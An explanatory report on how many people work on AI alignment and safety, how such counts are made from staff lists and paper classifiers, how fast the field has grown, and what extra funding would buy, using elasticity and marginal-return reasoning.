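# How many people work on AI alignment, what is spent on it, and what more money would buy

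## What is counted, and what a marginal return means

AI alignment research is technical work on making AI systems do what their developers and users intend, including when the systems are very capable. AI companies, universities, non-profit institutes and government bodies do this work, and the money comes from company budgets, private donations and public funds. The field is young and has no settled boundary, so its size is open to dispute.

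Suppose a science ministry must decide how much to spend on alignment research each year, say £5 million, £50 million or £500 million. The number of people already doing this work and what they cost describe the field as it stands, but a headcount isn't enough to work out what another £10 million would add. A field of 300 people may be small because nobody has offered to pay for more, or because only 300 people know how to do the work. The extra £10 million would achieve a good deal in the first case and very little in the second.

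### The field and its parts

Researchers do not agree on what "alignment" means. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which came out of an international meeting that April, notes that the literature contains many definitions, some of them incompatible. A common one requires an AI's goals, values and behaviours to match what its creators or operators intend. But scientists cannot yet tell what coherent goals or values, if any, current systems have, so most of the research deals with behaviour alone. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026) keep goals and values in their glossary definition, but say that the present emphasis is on behaviour and warn that other authors use the same terms differently.

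The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, runs a fund named the Alignment Project. AISI's *Our priority research areas* invites work on either of two problems: how to design AI systems that do not attempt actions that endanger collective security, and how to stop systems from carrying out such actions even when they attempt them. Researchers usually call the second problem "control". AISI includes both alignment and control in the fund's scope, but Casper and colleagues list control as a separate area, so the fund pays for some work that they would not classify as alignment.

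Most counts of the field use a wider category, technical AI safety, which includes alignment research, interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model), evaluations (tests of what a model can do and tends to do), robustness (keeping behaviour as intended on unfamiliar or hostile inputs) and related work such as control. Non-technical AI safety is work on AI risk through policy, governance, advocacy and forecasting. The line between the two is not always clear. Casper and colleagues limit themselves to technical research, excluding policy research, but their priorities include screening commercial DNA orders and shared reporting of AI incidents.

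Some engineers reject treating alignment as part of safety. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, a 2026 paper that draws on systems and safety engineering, argues that alignment concerns whether a system meets its intent, which is a requirement like any other, and that developers who treat it as a safety measure avoid the harder job of preventing harm. The objection has force, because a model that faithfully follows a criminal's instructions does what its user intends and can still cause harm. Classifying alignment as technical safety is a convention that makes counts comparable, and it does not guarantee that each advance in alignment makes anyone safer.

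These boundaries matter even for a single person. Suppose a full-time university researcher spends half her year building benchmarks for language models (standard sets of tasks that score what a model can do) and the other half on alignment methods. A count of alignment research should include half of her time. A count of technical AI safety, which covers evaluation, may include all of it, depending on what her benchmarks are for. If they test whether a model can help with a cyberattack, few people would object to including them. But if they test school mathematics, and companies use the scores to advertise new models, that work looks like ordinary AI research. Even then, it is arguably safety work, since Casper and colleagues' chapter on risk assessment uses as an example a benchmark of how reliably models complete software tasks of various lengths.

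### Counting people

OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, the guide that national statistical offices use for research statistics, defines the full-time equivalent (FTE) as the hours actually spent on research in a period, usually a calendar year, divided by the hours people conventionally work in that period. Two half-time researchers therefore make one FTE. A full-time employee who spends 30% of their time on research counts as 0.3, and a full-time researcher who joins for only six months of the year counts as 0.5. These fractions multiply, so a person on a 40% contract who spends 60% of it on research for half the year counts as 0.12. By convention, nobody counts as more than one FTE, even if they work overtime.

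Headcount is the number of people who contribute, however much of their time they give. The benchmark-building researcher counts as follows in each of the two units.

| Category | FTE | Headcount |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | 0.5 | 1 |
| Technical AI safety, if her benchmarks qualify | 1 | 1 |
| Technical AI safety, if they do not | 0.5 | 1 |
| Non-technical AI safety | 0 | 0 |

Headcounts can also mislead. Someone who works for two institutions will probably be counted twice, so the OECD suggests reading an aggregate headcount as a number of jobs and prefers FTEs as a measure of human effort. It also recommends leaving out anyone who spends less than a tenth of the year on research. A hundred professors who each spend a twentieth of their time on alignment could therefore be counted as 100 people, five FTEs or, under that threshold, zero. The OECD also separates researchers from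 technicians and other support staff, whereas a total of all employees at safety organisations combines them.

Such choices greatly change the published totals. For example, one count for 2025 is about 1,100 FTEs for AI safety as a whole. About 600 of those are technical, and fewer still are in alignment research in the narrow sense.

Using one definition for spending and another for headcount can do more damage than choosing a poor definition. Suppose £100 million a year goes to technical AI safety and supports 500 FTEs, 200 of them in alignment. Each FTE costs £200,000. An official who divides the £100 million by the 200 alignment FTEs gets £500,000 each, and will expect a £10 million budget to support 20 people when it could support 50.

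FTEs and headcounts both measure a stock, the number of people in the field at a given time or over a year. Entrants and leavers are flows, and a ministry's money usually changes the flows. If 100 people enter a field each year and each stays for five years, the field settles at 500. A permanent programme that adds 20 entrants a year raises the stock by 100, but only after five years. A single cohort of 20 raises it by 20 for five years. Persuading everyone to stay for six years instead of five also eventually adds 100 people, without extra recruitment. A training scheme's graduate count is therefore weak evidence of growth unless the number of people leaving the field is also known.

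### Average and marginal returns

An average return is a programme's total results divided by its total cost. A marginal return is the extra result from the next unit of money or labour. A ministry deciding whether to add money needs the marginal return, but the average is usually easier to find.

The average and marginal return can be very different. Imagine a fund that receives ten strong applications, each costing £1 million and producing five useful findings. For £10 million the fund gets 50 findings, an average of five per million. The eleventh application is weak, costs the same, and has a one in ten chance of producing a single finding. The marginal return is now 0.1 expected findings per million, a fiftieth of the average. If the fund pays for it anyway, the average is still about 4.6 findings per million, and someone who saw only the average would recommend a bigger budget.

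Fixed costs can instead leave the marginal return above the average. A new laboratory might need £4 million of secure computers and test software before anyone can run an experiment, after which every further £1 million produces four findings. Once it has spent £5 million, the laboratory has averaged 0.8 findings per million, compared with the fund's five. But its next million will buy four findings, while the fund's next million will buy a tenth of one, so moving money from the laboratory to the fund because of the averages would reduce the number of findings.

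Elasticity expresses the comparison in percentages. It is the percentage change in one quantity when another changes by one per cent. If $x$ is total spending and $R$ is the total result, then

$$\text{elasticity}=\frac{\Delta R/R}{\Delta x/x}=\frac{\Delta R/\Delta x}{R/x}=\frac{\text{marginal return}}{\text{average return}}$$

At £10 million the fund's elasticity is 0.1 divided by 5, or 0.02, so a 10% larger budget brings 0.2% more findings. At £5 million the laboratory's elasticity is 4 divided by 0.8, or 5. An elasticity of one means results grow in proportion to spending. Because the measure has no units, economists can use it to compare fields that count their results differently.

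An elasticity holds only near the level of spending where it was measured. The fund's elasticity was one up to the tenth application, then fell to 0.02 at the eleventh. The laboratory's falls gradually as the fixed cost spreads over more work, reaching 1.25 at £20 million. An elasticity measured from a rise of a few per cent may therefore be a poor guide for a ministry that plans to multiply a budget by ten.

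Absorptive capacity is the amount of extra money a field can spend in a given time before the quality of what it buys falls sharply. For the imaginary fund it is £10 million a round. If ten more strong applications arrive next year, the fund could spend £20 million well over two years, but it would waste half of that by spending it all this year. Money can also slowly increase capacity by paying for some of what limits it, such as people who can supervise newcomers or judge proposals. For this reason, *AI safety philanthropic capital* (PierreChuzeville, 2026), a forum post that introduces a scenario model, separates the question of how much new philanthropic money could reach AI safety over the next decade from the question of how much of it the field could use well. Estimates of the first tend to draw more attention because they are large, but someone setting a budget needs estimates of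 the second at least as much.

### From money to lower risk

The ministry in these examples values "findings" only as a means to lower risk from AI. Money reduces that risk, if at all, by funding researchers, who produce findings, which in turn lower the risk. Each of these three steps has its own return: how many researchers an extra million brings in, how many findings an extra researcher produces, and how far an extra finding reduces the risk.

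For small changes, the elasticities of the three steps multiply. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10% more money brings 6% more researchers, because part of it goes on higher salaries, that 10% more researchers produce 5% more findings, and that 10% more findings lower the risk by 2%. The product of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2 is 0.06, so 10% more money lowers the risk by 0.6%. This chain is a simplification, since money also buys computing power, which can raise the output of existing researchers. But a good result at one step proves little by itself, because the product is zero if any of the three elasticities is zero.

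Counting the researchers added by new funding can mislead. A ministry that pays 20 people may record 20 new researchers, but if 12 of them left another safety team to take the job, the field has gained only eight, or more if that team finds replacements. Even an accurate count of added researchers doesn't determine how much findings will increase. Newcomers need supervision from people who would otherwise be doing research, and separate teams may unknowingly solve the same problem. Papers are easy to count, but the total gives a repeated result the same weight as a new method.

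Whether research findings lower risk depends partly on people whom the research grant does not pay. Casper and colleagues write that methods that already existed could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods will not be enough unless developers also have stronger incentives to adopt them and are held accountable when they do not. They judge the science on child safety and image-based abuse to be comparatively mature, and see the obstacles there as standardisation, adoption and safeguards that are too easy to remove. A research programme in that area could recruit and publish well but change very little. A single finding that every large developer adopts could also justify a programme, even if nobody uses its other 49 findings.

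Even afterwards, it is hard to tell whether the risk fell. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that nobody can infer misalignment from outcomes alone. Recent definitions count deceptive or unauthorised behaviour as misaligned even if it causes no harm, and if every bad outcome also counts as misalignment, the word explains all failures and no longer describes anything testable. The paper proposes specifying the intended behaviour in advance and judging the system against it. A rise or fall in AI accidents over a year is therefore weak evidence about whether the ministry's grants worked, unless somebody wrote down beforehand how the systems should behave and how often they would go wrong without the research.

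## Counting staff organisation by organisation

The figure of about 1,100 FTEs for AI safety in 2025 comes from Stephen McAleese, who has twice estimated the field's size by listing its organisations and adding up their staff. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022) gives about 300 technical and 100 non-technical FTEs. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (September 2025) gives about 600 and 500. Both are forum posts that no journal reviewed, but McAleese published his figures for each organisation, so readers can check the totals and see how much they would change under different judgements.

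### How the counts work

In 2022 McAleese counted people working to reduce existential risk from advanced AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad. He left out people working on subjects such as the safety of self-driving cars. His "researchers" include engineers and analysts as well as scientists. For each organisation he checked the staff page, asked people who worked there, counted the names on its safety publications, each once, or, failing those, used LinkedIn. He then gave a best guess and a 95% interval. The best guesses add up to 277 for technical work and 86 for non-technical work, which he rounded up to 300 and 100.

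Adding up the ends of the intervals gives 99 to 558 technical researchers. This wide range may be about right, because the errors probably have a common cause. Somebody who defines safety work broadly will do so at every organisation. If the errors were independent, they would mostly cancel and the range would be too wide, since the total can only be as low as 99 if every guess is too high.

The biggest row in the technical table is "Other", with 80 people, or 29% of the technical total. It covers independent researchers, doctoral students and participants in training programmes. McAleese first estimated this number by counting authors on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research. After a reader pointed out that several of the leading authors worked for organisations already in the table, he went through six months of authors by hand.

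For the 2025 count, McAleese searched for organisations with Google and Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that compiles reports from the web, and then visited their websites. He used team pages, LinkedIn and publications to make what he calls "an intuitive guess" of each organisation's safety FTEs. At the large AI companies he counted only teams that work on safety or interpretability full-time. This time he gave no intervals and left out the "Other" row. Six organisations account for 35% of the technical total: AISI (50), Anthropic (40), the evaluation group METR (31), Google DeepMind and Apart Research (30 each) and the interpretability company Goodfire (29).

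### Checking the technical rows

The table he first posted had 620 technical FTEs at active organisations. Apart Research, which runs research hackathons, was in it twice, with 10 FTEs and with 40. When a reader asked whether one row was for core staff and the other for volunteers, McAleese said that it was simply a mistake. He now has a single row of 30, and the total is 604. (It fell by 16 and not 20 because the original rows added up to four more than the total he had printed.)

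Other readers corrected rows they knew about. A member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley, put its technical staff at about 18 FTEs, compared with 10 in the table. Someone else thought that Google DeepMind's safety team had passed 40. With both changes, the total is 622, almost the same as before. Errors in single rows don't seem to affect the total much, as long as some are too high and others too low.

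The missing "Other" row matters more. Adding back the 80 people counted there in 2022 brings the total to 702. If the number of people outside the listed organisations has grown as fast as the number inside, it would now be about 250, for a total of about 875.

| Correction, each added to the one above | Technical FTEs |
|---|---|
| Table as first posted | 620 |
| Apart Research in one row | 604 |
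| Center for Human-Compatible AI at 18 | 612 |
| Google DeepMind at 40 | 622 |
| "Other" row of 80, as in 2022 | 702 |
| "Other" row in the same proportion as in 2022 (replaces the 80) | 875 |

The last figure is probably too high a correction for this one omission, because some of these people may already be in the table. Participants in the MATS training programme were counted under "Other" in 2022, but MATS now has its own row.

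The Berkeley researcher mainly objected to counting by organisation at all. He said plenty of academics work on AI safety more or less full-time without using the label or belonging to a safety organisation. He expected that leaving them out would lower the count by more than including safety organisations' staff who do other work would raise it. He suggested calling the result the number of people working at AI safety organisations, and McAleese agreed that this is what he measures, as a proxy for the size of the field. Coverage of Chinese institutes is clearly incomplete. The technical table has one group from China, Yaodong Yang's at Peking University, with 10 FTEs, and the Berkeley researcher pointed out that it omits a Beijing institute with "AI safety" in its name.

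The count is also too high in places. MATS, Constellation and the London Initiative for AI Safety, which exist largely to train or house researchers, have 48 FTEs between them. If those 48 people run programmes and offices, excluding them reduces the technical total from 604 FTEs to 556.

The biggest uncertainty may be how to count staff at AI companies. In its *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), the consultancy Arb Research guesses that more than 500 FTEs "in some sense" work on adjusting commercial models so that they behave as intended. McAleese counts 90 technical FTEs at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta combined. Counting that product work as alignment research could nearly double his overall total without adding any organisations.

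### How fast the technical field is growing

McAleese fitted an exponential curve to the technical FTEs of each year from 2010 to 2025 and got growth of 21% a year. His headline totals imply faster growth, since an increase from 300 to 620 in three years is about 27% a year. Using the unrounded 277 and the corrected 604 gives 30%.

Part of the gap arises because the curve includes the slow 2010s. The rest arises because McAleese had no historical staff numbers. He took each organisation's size in 2025 and assumed it had been that size since its founding, as he confirmed to readers on the forum LessWrong. His estimate therefore gives Google DeepMind 30 safety FTEs in 2010, the year it opened. With 10 each at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute, the total is 50 technical FTEs for 2010, and it rises to only 56 for 2015. A reader who was around in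 2015 would have guessed at most 30 for that year, and McAleese accepted that his number was too high.

Inflating the early years makes later growth look slower than it was. Under the same assumption, the total can rise only when a new organisation opens, because anyone hired by an existing one is counted in every year since it opened. Organisations that opened in 2023 add 136 FTEs, those from 2024 add 83 and those from 2025 add 24. When one reader thought the curve was levelling off, McAleese replied that it was only September and that some of the year's new organisations did not exist yet. That surely explains part of this, but even if AISI had doubled its staff in 2025, the whole curve from 2023 onwards would have been higher and its last stretch just as flat.

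In his 2022 model, McAleese assumed that each organisation had grown in a straight line from zero at its founding. This produced growth of 28% a year and a forecast of 484 technical FTEs for 2025, about 20% below the 604 he later counted. The forecast was low partly because he had fitted the model to an earlier set of staff numbers that add up to only 237, rather than to his final figure of 277. Growth of 28% a year from 277 gives 581, within 4% of the new count. But the new count comes from a much longer list of organisations, so the close match doesn't show that the model was right.

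If every organisation in the 2025 table started with one FTE and grew in a straight line to its present size, the total was about 25 in 2015, which agrees well with the reader's memory. The total for 2022 comes to about 158, which must be too low, because McAleese had found 197 people at named organisations that year. Conjecture, the Center for AI Safety and the Fund for Alignment Research each had about ten people in their founding year. Assuming constant staffing therefore overestimates past totals, while assuming steady growth from one person underestimates them. The 2025 table is consistent with annual growth since 2022 of anywhere from 16% to 56%, depending on the assumption.

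Matching the two tables row by row works better. Organisations that McAleese named in 2022 had 197 technical FTEs then and have 223 now. Newer organisations have 238. The other 143 are at organisations that existed in 2022 but that he did not list separately, such as the Stanford Center for AI Safety. If he had listed them at their present size instead of using an "Other" row, his 2022 total would have been 340.

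| Basis for comparison | 2022 | 2025 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline totals | 300 | 620 | 27% |
| Unrounded and corrected totals | 277 | 604 | 30% |
| 2022 total with older organisations added | 340 | 604 | 21% |
| Only organisations named in 2022 | 197 | 223 | 4% |
| 2025 table, constant staff since founding | 386 | 604 | 16% |
| 2025 table, steady growth from one person | 158 | 604 | 56% |

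The figure of 340 is probably too high, because some of those older organisations will have grown since 2022, and 277 is probably too low. Annual growth of 20–30% therefore seems reasonable for the organisations McAleese knows about. Another reader worried that safety research, growing at 21% a year, is falling behind because the number of people making AI more capable is growing by 30–40%. Safety research may well be falling behind, but the constant-staff assumption exaggerates the difference.

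The matching also shows that organisations from the 2022 list added only 26 FTEs net, as large gains at Anthropic and Apart Research were partly offset by closures and shrinking teams elsewhere. Nearly all the rest of the increase was at organisations that were new, or new to the list. If that pattern continues, a funder who wants the field to grow quickly will need people who can found and run new groups, as well as researchers to work in them.

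### Why past years keep going up

In 2022 McAleese estimated that fewer than 50 people had worked on technical safety in 2016, but his 2025 table implies 108 for the same year. A LessWrong reader noticed that such revisions always go up, and suggested that with each update McAleese discovers people who have been in the field for years. The reader reasoned that if he is still missing people at the same rate, the true figure would be 50–100% higher than the current count, or between 900 and 1,200. McAleese answered that he had added organisations, but had also switched from assuming steady growth to assuming constant staff.

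The second reason explains almost all of the change for 2016. Only four of the 108 FTEs come from rows that weren't in the 2022 table. Assuming steady growth reduces the 108 to about 34, which is roughly his earlier estimate. So this revision isn't evidence that he keeps overlooking people.

The case for a large undercount is stronger for 2022, because the older organisations that McAleese added later would have raised that year's total from 277 to as many as 340. That is an increase of up to 23%, still well below 50–100%. The 2025 count may still be far too low, but the evidence for that is the missing academics and Chinese institutes, and the size of past revisions adds little to it.

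### The jump in non-technical staff

The non-technical total rose much faster, from 86 to 489 in the rows McAleese printed (he gives 500 in the text, for a slightly longer list). Matching the tables again splits the increase of 403 as follows.

| Source of the increase | FTEs |
|---|---|
| Growth at the 12 organisations in both tables | +90 |
| Organisations dating from 2023 or later | +195 |
| Older organisations that he had not listed in 2022 | +128 |
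| The 2022 "Other" row, which he dropped | −10 |

Wider coverage therefore accounts for about 118 of the 403, or 29%. Some of the growth at organisations that were already in the earlier count is also doubtful. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, in Cambridge, went from 4 FTEs to 25, but a researcher who works there said that perhaps a quarter of its work concerns risks from the most advanced AI. He expected the same of other broad institutes, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute. McAleese conceded that his guesses for such institutes may have been too high. Counting only a quarter of the staff at these two would reduce the total by 30 FTEs, to 459. The researcher also asked why the table included Google DeepMind's governance staff but not Anthropic's, and McAleese said he would add more companies.

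The definition also changed. In 2022 McAleese counted research on governance, policy and the field itself. The 2025 table includes advocacy, with 79 FTEs at groups such as Pause AI and ControlAI. If we exclude advocates at the newer organisations and count only a quarter of Leverhulme's staff, between a third and nearly half of the jump from 86 to 489 comes from counting more kinds of work and more organisations. The rest is still roughly two and a half to three times the whole 2022 total.

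Google Scholar tags provide one rough check from outside the tables. McAleese found 45 researchers with the tag "AI governance" in 2022 and over 300 in 2025. Researchers choose these tags themselves, and a fashionable label attracts people who were already doing similar work, but a rise that large would be surprising if the field had barely grown. McAleese's growth rate is less useful, because he describes a straight line through the non-technical totals as growth of about 30% a year. A straight line adds the same number of people every year, so its percentage growth keeps falling.

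### Estimates from 80,000 Hours

The careers charity 80,000 Hours has published figures for several years. In *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, Hilton (2023) estimated the total at 400 FTEs, with a 90% interval from 200 to 1,000, and judged that about three quarters of them did technical work. He excluded people still training for the field and work that reduces the risk only indirectly.

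Hilton combined three methods to reach this estimate. The first used AI Watch, a public database of people and organisations. The second adapted an estimate by Gavin Leech that includes a share of academic computer science. The third was McAleese's 2022 count with minor changes.

| Method | Technical FTEs (mean) | Governance and strategy FTEs (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| AI Watch database | 196 | 151 |
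| Leech's method, with academics | 580 | 100 |
| McAleese's 2022 count | 267 | 81 |

He took the geometric mean of the three (the cube root of their product), which is about 312 for technical work and 107 for the rest. The combined total is close to McAleese's 400, but it isn't independent support for that figure because McAleese's estimate is one of the three inputs. The only method that tries to include academics outside safety organisations gives 580 technical FTEs, more than twice as many as McAleese's organisational list. That fits the Berkeley researcher's complaint, but the estimate's interval, 125 to 1,848, is too wide to establish how many such academics there are.

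Hilton also estimated that another 800 or so people worked in supporting roles, with an interval from 2 to 2,357. Including them would triple his total. He spent about two days on the estimates and thought more time would not be worth it, because the field would be badly neglected with either 300 or 400 people. That is reasonable for a reader choosing a career, but a ministry would need a more precise count to know whether its £10 million would enlarge the field by a tenth or by a fiftieth.

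80,000 Hours now gives a much higher figure. Its *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* estimates that "a few thousand people" now work on major AI risks, though not all of them focus on AI systems that seek power. It cites the total of 1,100 but calls it a possible undercount because it covers only organisations that brand themselves as working on AI safety. Benjamin Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, told a reader of his newsletter that thousands of people work on misalignment and that he was fairly confident the number wasn't in the tens of thousands. He based this on his knowledge of the organisations. He also said 80,000 Hours had commissioned newer estimates from a superforecaster (someone with a strong record in forecasting tournaments) that were still unpublished.

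These higher numbers are plausible, given what McAleese leaves out, but nobody can check them row by row or separate the technical part from the rest. For technical safety, McAleese's 600 is better treated as a minimum than a central estimate, because it counts only people an outsider can find, and the corrections for unlisted researchers are larger than any obvious overcount.

Nobody appears to have published a full count for 2026. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a survey of about three years of writing on hiring in the field, lists "reasonably reliable estimates" of the field's current size among the things somebody should publish. The latest estimate it rates as high-quality is Hilton's from 2023, which it mistakenly credits to Todd. If the organisations in McAleese's table kept growing by 20–30% a year, they would have had about 725 to 785 technical FTEs by September 2026. This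 is only an extrapolation, and it has the same gaps as the table.

### From a headcount to a target

A reader commenting on Hilton's post asked whether 400 people ought to become 500 or 500,000. McAleese took up the question in 2025 and suggested a minimum of a few thousand FTEs. He compared AI safety with other large technical projects, using figures he got from ChatGPT with web search: about 2,000 researchers for the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, 3,000 for the Human Genome Project, and 2,000 engineers and scientists for the ITER fusion experiment. McAleese noted that the answer depends on the comparison chosen, since the Apollo programme took around 400,000 people and Newton worked out the law of gravitation alone. The projects on his list also had goals that everyone could recognise once they were reached. Alignment researchers don't agree on what reaching theirs would look like, so the comparison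 is weak support for any particular number.

He had also tried to work out what extra researchers would produce. In 2022 McAleese applied Lotka's law, an old regularity about how unevenly scientists publish:

$$Y=\frac{C}{X^{n}}$$

Here $Y$ is the number of authors who publish $X$ articles, $C$ is the number who publish just one, and $n$ measures how quickly $Y$ falls as $X$ rises. Posts on the Alignment Forum over six months fitted $n=2.3$, with about 80 authors writing one post, 16 writing two and 6 writing three. He found that doubling $C$ doubles the total number of posts, and concluded that a field's output rises in proportion to its number of researchers.

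McAleese's conclusion follows directly from his formula, because $C$ multiplies every term and doubling it therefore doubles the total, whatever $n$ is. He in effect assumes that the next 80 authors would be just like the first 80, which gives an elasticity of one between researchers and posts. But people who join because a new grant pays for them may be less productive than those who came without one. McAleese did warn that more posts need not mean faster progress, unless researchers can split the large problems into parts and work on them separately.

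## Counting research papers instead of people

Headcounts based on staff pages leave out academics who work on safety without belonging to a safety organisation. Several groups have instead counted published papers, which include these academics' work. There are too many papers for a team to read, so a computer program sorts them, and the totals depend heavily on the definition of safety research it applies.

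### A model trained on a broad definition

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) is a data project at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* counts about 45,000 articles on AI safety from 2018 to 2023, or about 2% of all AI research. The number published each year rose by 312% over that period, or about 33% a year.

ETO wrote its own, deliberately broad definition of safety research as research on making AI systems perform their intended functions in real-world conditions with minimal adverse side effects. The definition covers alignment, monitoring and control, but also explainability, biased training data, robustness to noisy inputs and the training of users. It excludes research agendas, philosophical arguments about what fairness means, and most work on privacy, and policy research seldom qualifies. A paper on whether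 a hospital's image classifier still works with a new scanner would probably count.

According to ETO's *Documentation*, staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each one as safety research or not. They then wrote 83 simple rules for telling the two apart, most of which look for particular words, venues or dates. They used the rules to give rough labels to these articles and 15,000 others about AI, and trained a statistical model on those labels. The model sorted the English-language AI articles in a collection of over 280 million scholarly works.

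On hand-labelled test articles, 73% of those the model marked as safety research were correct (its precision), and it found 80% of all the safety research articles (its recall). If these rates held everywhere, about 33,000 of the 45,000 articles it marked would be safety research, and the true total would be about 41,000, since the two kinds of error would nearly cancel.

They probably don't hold for AI research as a whole, because perhaps one article in fifty there is safety research, compared with about three in ten of the test articles, judging from the published scores. At that rate, if the model wrongly marked just one in every hundred ordinary AI articles, about half of the 45,000 would be mistakes. People also find it hard to decide what counts as safety research. When other researchers at the Center independently labelled 256 of the articles, they agreed with the original label only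 75% of the time.

ETO's online almanac now covers 2019 to 2024. It gives no total for safety articles, but it lists 11,829 with an American author and puts their share at 21%, so the total must be about 55,000 to 58,000. The same calculation for all AI research gives 1.8 to 1.9 million articles, so safety makes up about 3% of AI research.

The share did not necessarily grow from 2% to 3% in a year, because the underlying data changed between the two editions. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* mentions more accurate records of where authors work. The American figures show how much such changes can matter. In the older edition, authors at American organisations contributed to 30% of 45,000 articles, or about 13,500. The number is lower in the newer edition, even though it covers 2024 instead of 2018 and American output rose by 66% between 2019 and 2024.

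The collection includes preprints but not research that companies keep private. ETO also limits the almanac to articles with an English title or abstract, because Chinese policies have made Chinese-language data hard to obtain. Authors at Chinese organisations account for 12% of the safety articles, compared with 25% of all AI articles. Chinese researchers may work less on safety, or they may publish more of that work in Chinese, but we can't tell which from English-language data.

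### Safety papers at three conferences

*How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, uses a narrower definition and a much smaller set of papers. It covers all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine-learning conferences. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, sorted the papers by title and abstract into four classes: AI safety (misalignment and the risks of the most advanced systems); truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. Much of what the observatory counts as safety research would therefore fall outside the AI safety class.

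The model marked 2,328 papers as safety research, or 4.2%. The share rose steeply.

| Year | Marked as safety | All papers accepted | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (no NeurIPS yet) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

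Interpretability is the largest topic, with 657 papers, followed by methods of alignment training with 457.

The post gives no error rate for the classifier, although the team published its prompts and the model's reasoning on each paper. Only nine of 2,701 papers in 2019 were labeled as safety research, so the classifier can't often have mislabeled the ordinary machine learning papers of that time. But it may have missed older papers that described the same problems in different words, which would exaggerate the growth since then.

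*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) reached similar figures with a different set of venues. Silva and Oduro argue that safety research neglects racism, and tested this by having language models classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences, including some on language processing and AI ethics. Safety's share rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, close to the 0.7% and 6.1% in the table. But the two counts also use similar definitions. Both give each paper one main topic and use "safety" only for the risks of highly capable systems. As Silva and Oduro point out, the models don't learn what counts as safety from the data, so the definitions are the main design decision.

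A wider definition of safety research gives a larger share of papers but slower growth. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on AI risks that it considers overlooked, covers the same three conferences plus those of the Association for Computational Linguistics. It counts about 600 safety papers in 2022, or 9% of the total, and over 2,000 in 2025, or 12%. Safety's share therefore grew by a third over those three years, compared with sixfold under the narrower definition.

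### Why the shares of 2% and 4.2% differ

The observatory's share is lower despite its broad definition, mainly because three quarters of the safety papers in the conference study date from 2025 and 2026, which the observatory's data don't cover. If the conference papers are restricted to similar years, the observatory's share is higher.

| Years | ETO, all AI research | Three conferences |
|---|---|---|
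| To 2023 (from 2018 for ETO, 2019 for the conferences) | about 2% | 0.9% |
| 2019–2024 | about 3% | 1.9% |
| 2019–2026 | no data | 4.2% |

The remaining difference comes partly from how safety is defined and partly from where the papers are published. The observatory counts safety articles as a share of everything published on AI in English, including nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine, whereas the conferences mostly publish new machine-learning methods. For 2019 to 2024, the observatory's method finds about 56,000 safety articles, while the conference count finds 585 papers. An official could conclude that safety is a neglected subject or that it isn't, depending on which source they used.

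*How much of ML research is about AI safety?* acknowledges that counting only accepted conference papers leaves out preprints, workshop papers, reports and blog posts, where much safety work appears. Some topics barely appear in the count. For example, only nine of the 2,328 papers are about control, a topic on which AISI's Alignment Project funds research.

Following citations brings preprints back into the count. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, by a former trader, starts from about 350 safety papers and adds some 8,000 others that cite at least three of them. Claude, Anthropic's language model, then read the ones it was confident were about safety. The database now holds close to 4,000 papers, though readers quickly found gaps, such as all of *Distill*, an online journal that published early interpretability work. The trader doubts that most of the papers in the database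 are substantive and thinks academics write most of them to advance their careers. This is one newcomer's impression, but it is a reason not to treat every paper as equal progress.

### Who writes the safety papers

The conference study's search of the papers' full text is its most useful part for counting researchers. The team listed safety organisations, training programmes and funders, searched for them in the affiliations and acknowledgements, and had a language model check every match. For 2026, it retrieved 954 of the 999 safety papers. Only 150 of those, or 16%, had a verified link to anyone on the list.

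The team describes the listed organisations' share as "slightly shrinking", which seems too mild. Across all years, about 600 of roughly 2,300 papers have a link to one of them, so the share before 2026 was about a third and has since halved. It was five out of nine in 2019, but nine papers are too few to mean much. The listed organisations publish more every year, but researchers elsewhere have increased their output much faster.

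Some of these researchers will work for companies that the team doesn't track, so they are not all academics. The finding also doesn't show that they care about the same risks as the safety organisations. The team did not score papers for their relevance to existential risk because it found that language models judge this poorly and that people disagree about it. It advises funders to improve the quality and relevance of existing researchers' work, instead of only adding more researchers and papers.

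### Turning papers into full-time researchers

Suppose that everyone publishes at the same rate. The organisation-by-organisation count, as first posted, gave 620 technical FTEs. If those people account for the 150 linked papers, the number of FTEs behind all 954 is

$$620\times\frac{954}{150}\approx 3{,}900$$

This arithmetic is illustrative and is not an estimate of the size of the field. The staff count is from September 2025, about when researchers were preparing papers for the 2026 conferences, so the dates fit. The other assumptions are weaker.

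Equal publication rates are the hardest to believe. The listed organisations' 150 papers work out at one for every four years of full-time work. Many of their staff write reports, test models or run training programmes, and may never submit anything to a conference. A university group with that record would have trouble getting its doctoral students to graduate. If outside researchers produce $k$ conference papers for each one that the same amount of work yields at a listed organisation, the total becomes

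$$N=620\left(1+\frac{804}{150\,k}\right)$$

where 804 is the number of papers without a link. Setting $k=2$ gives about 2,300 FTEs, and $k=4$ gives about 1,450. NeurIPS will add more papers for 2026, but it will add them to both groups, so it changes the result only if its mix is different.

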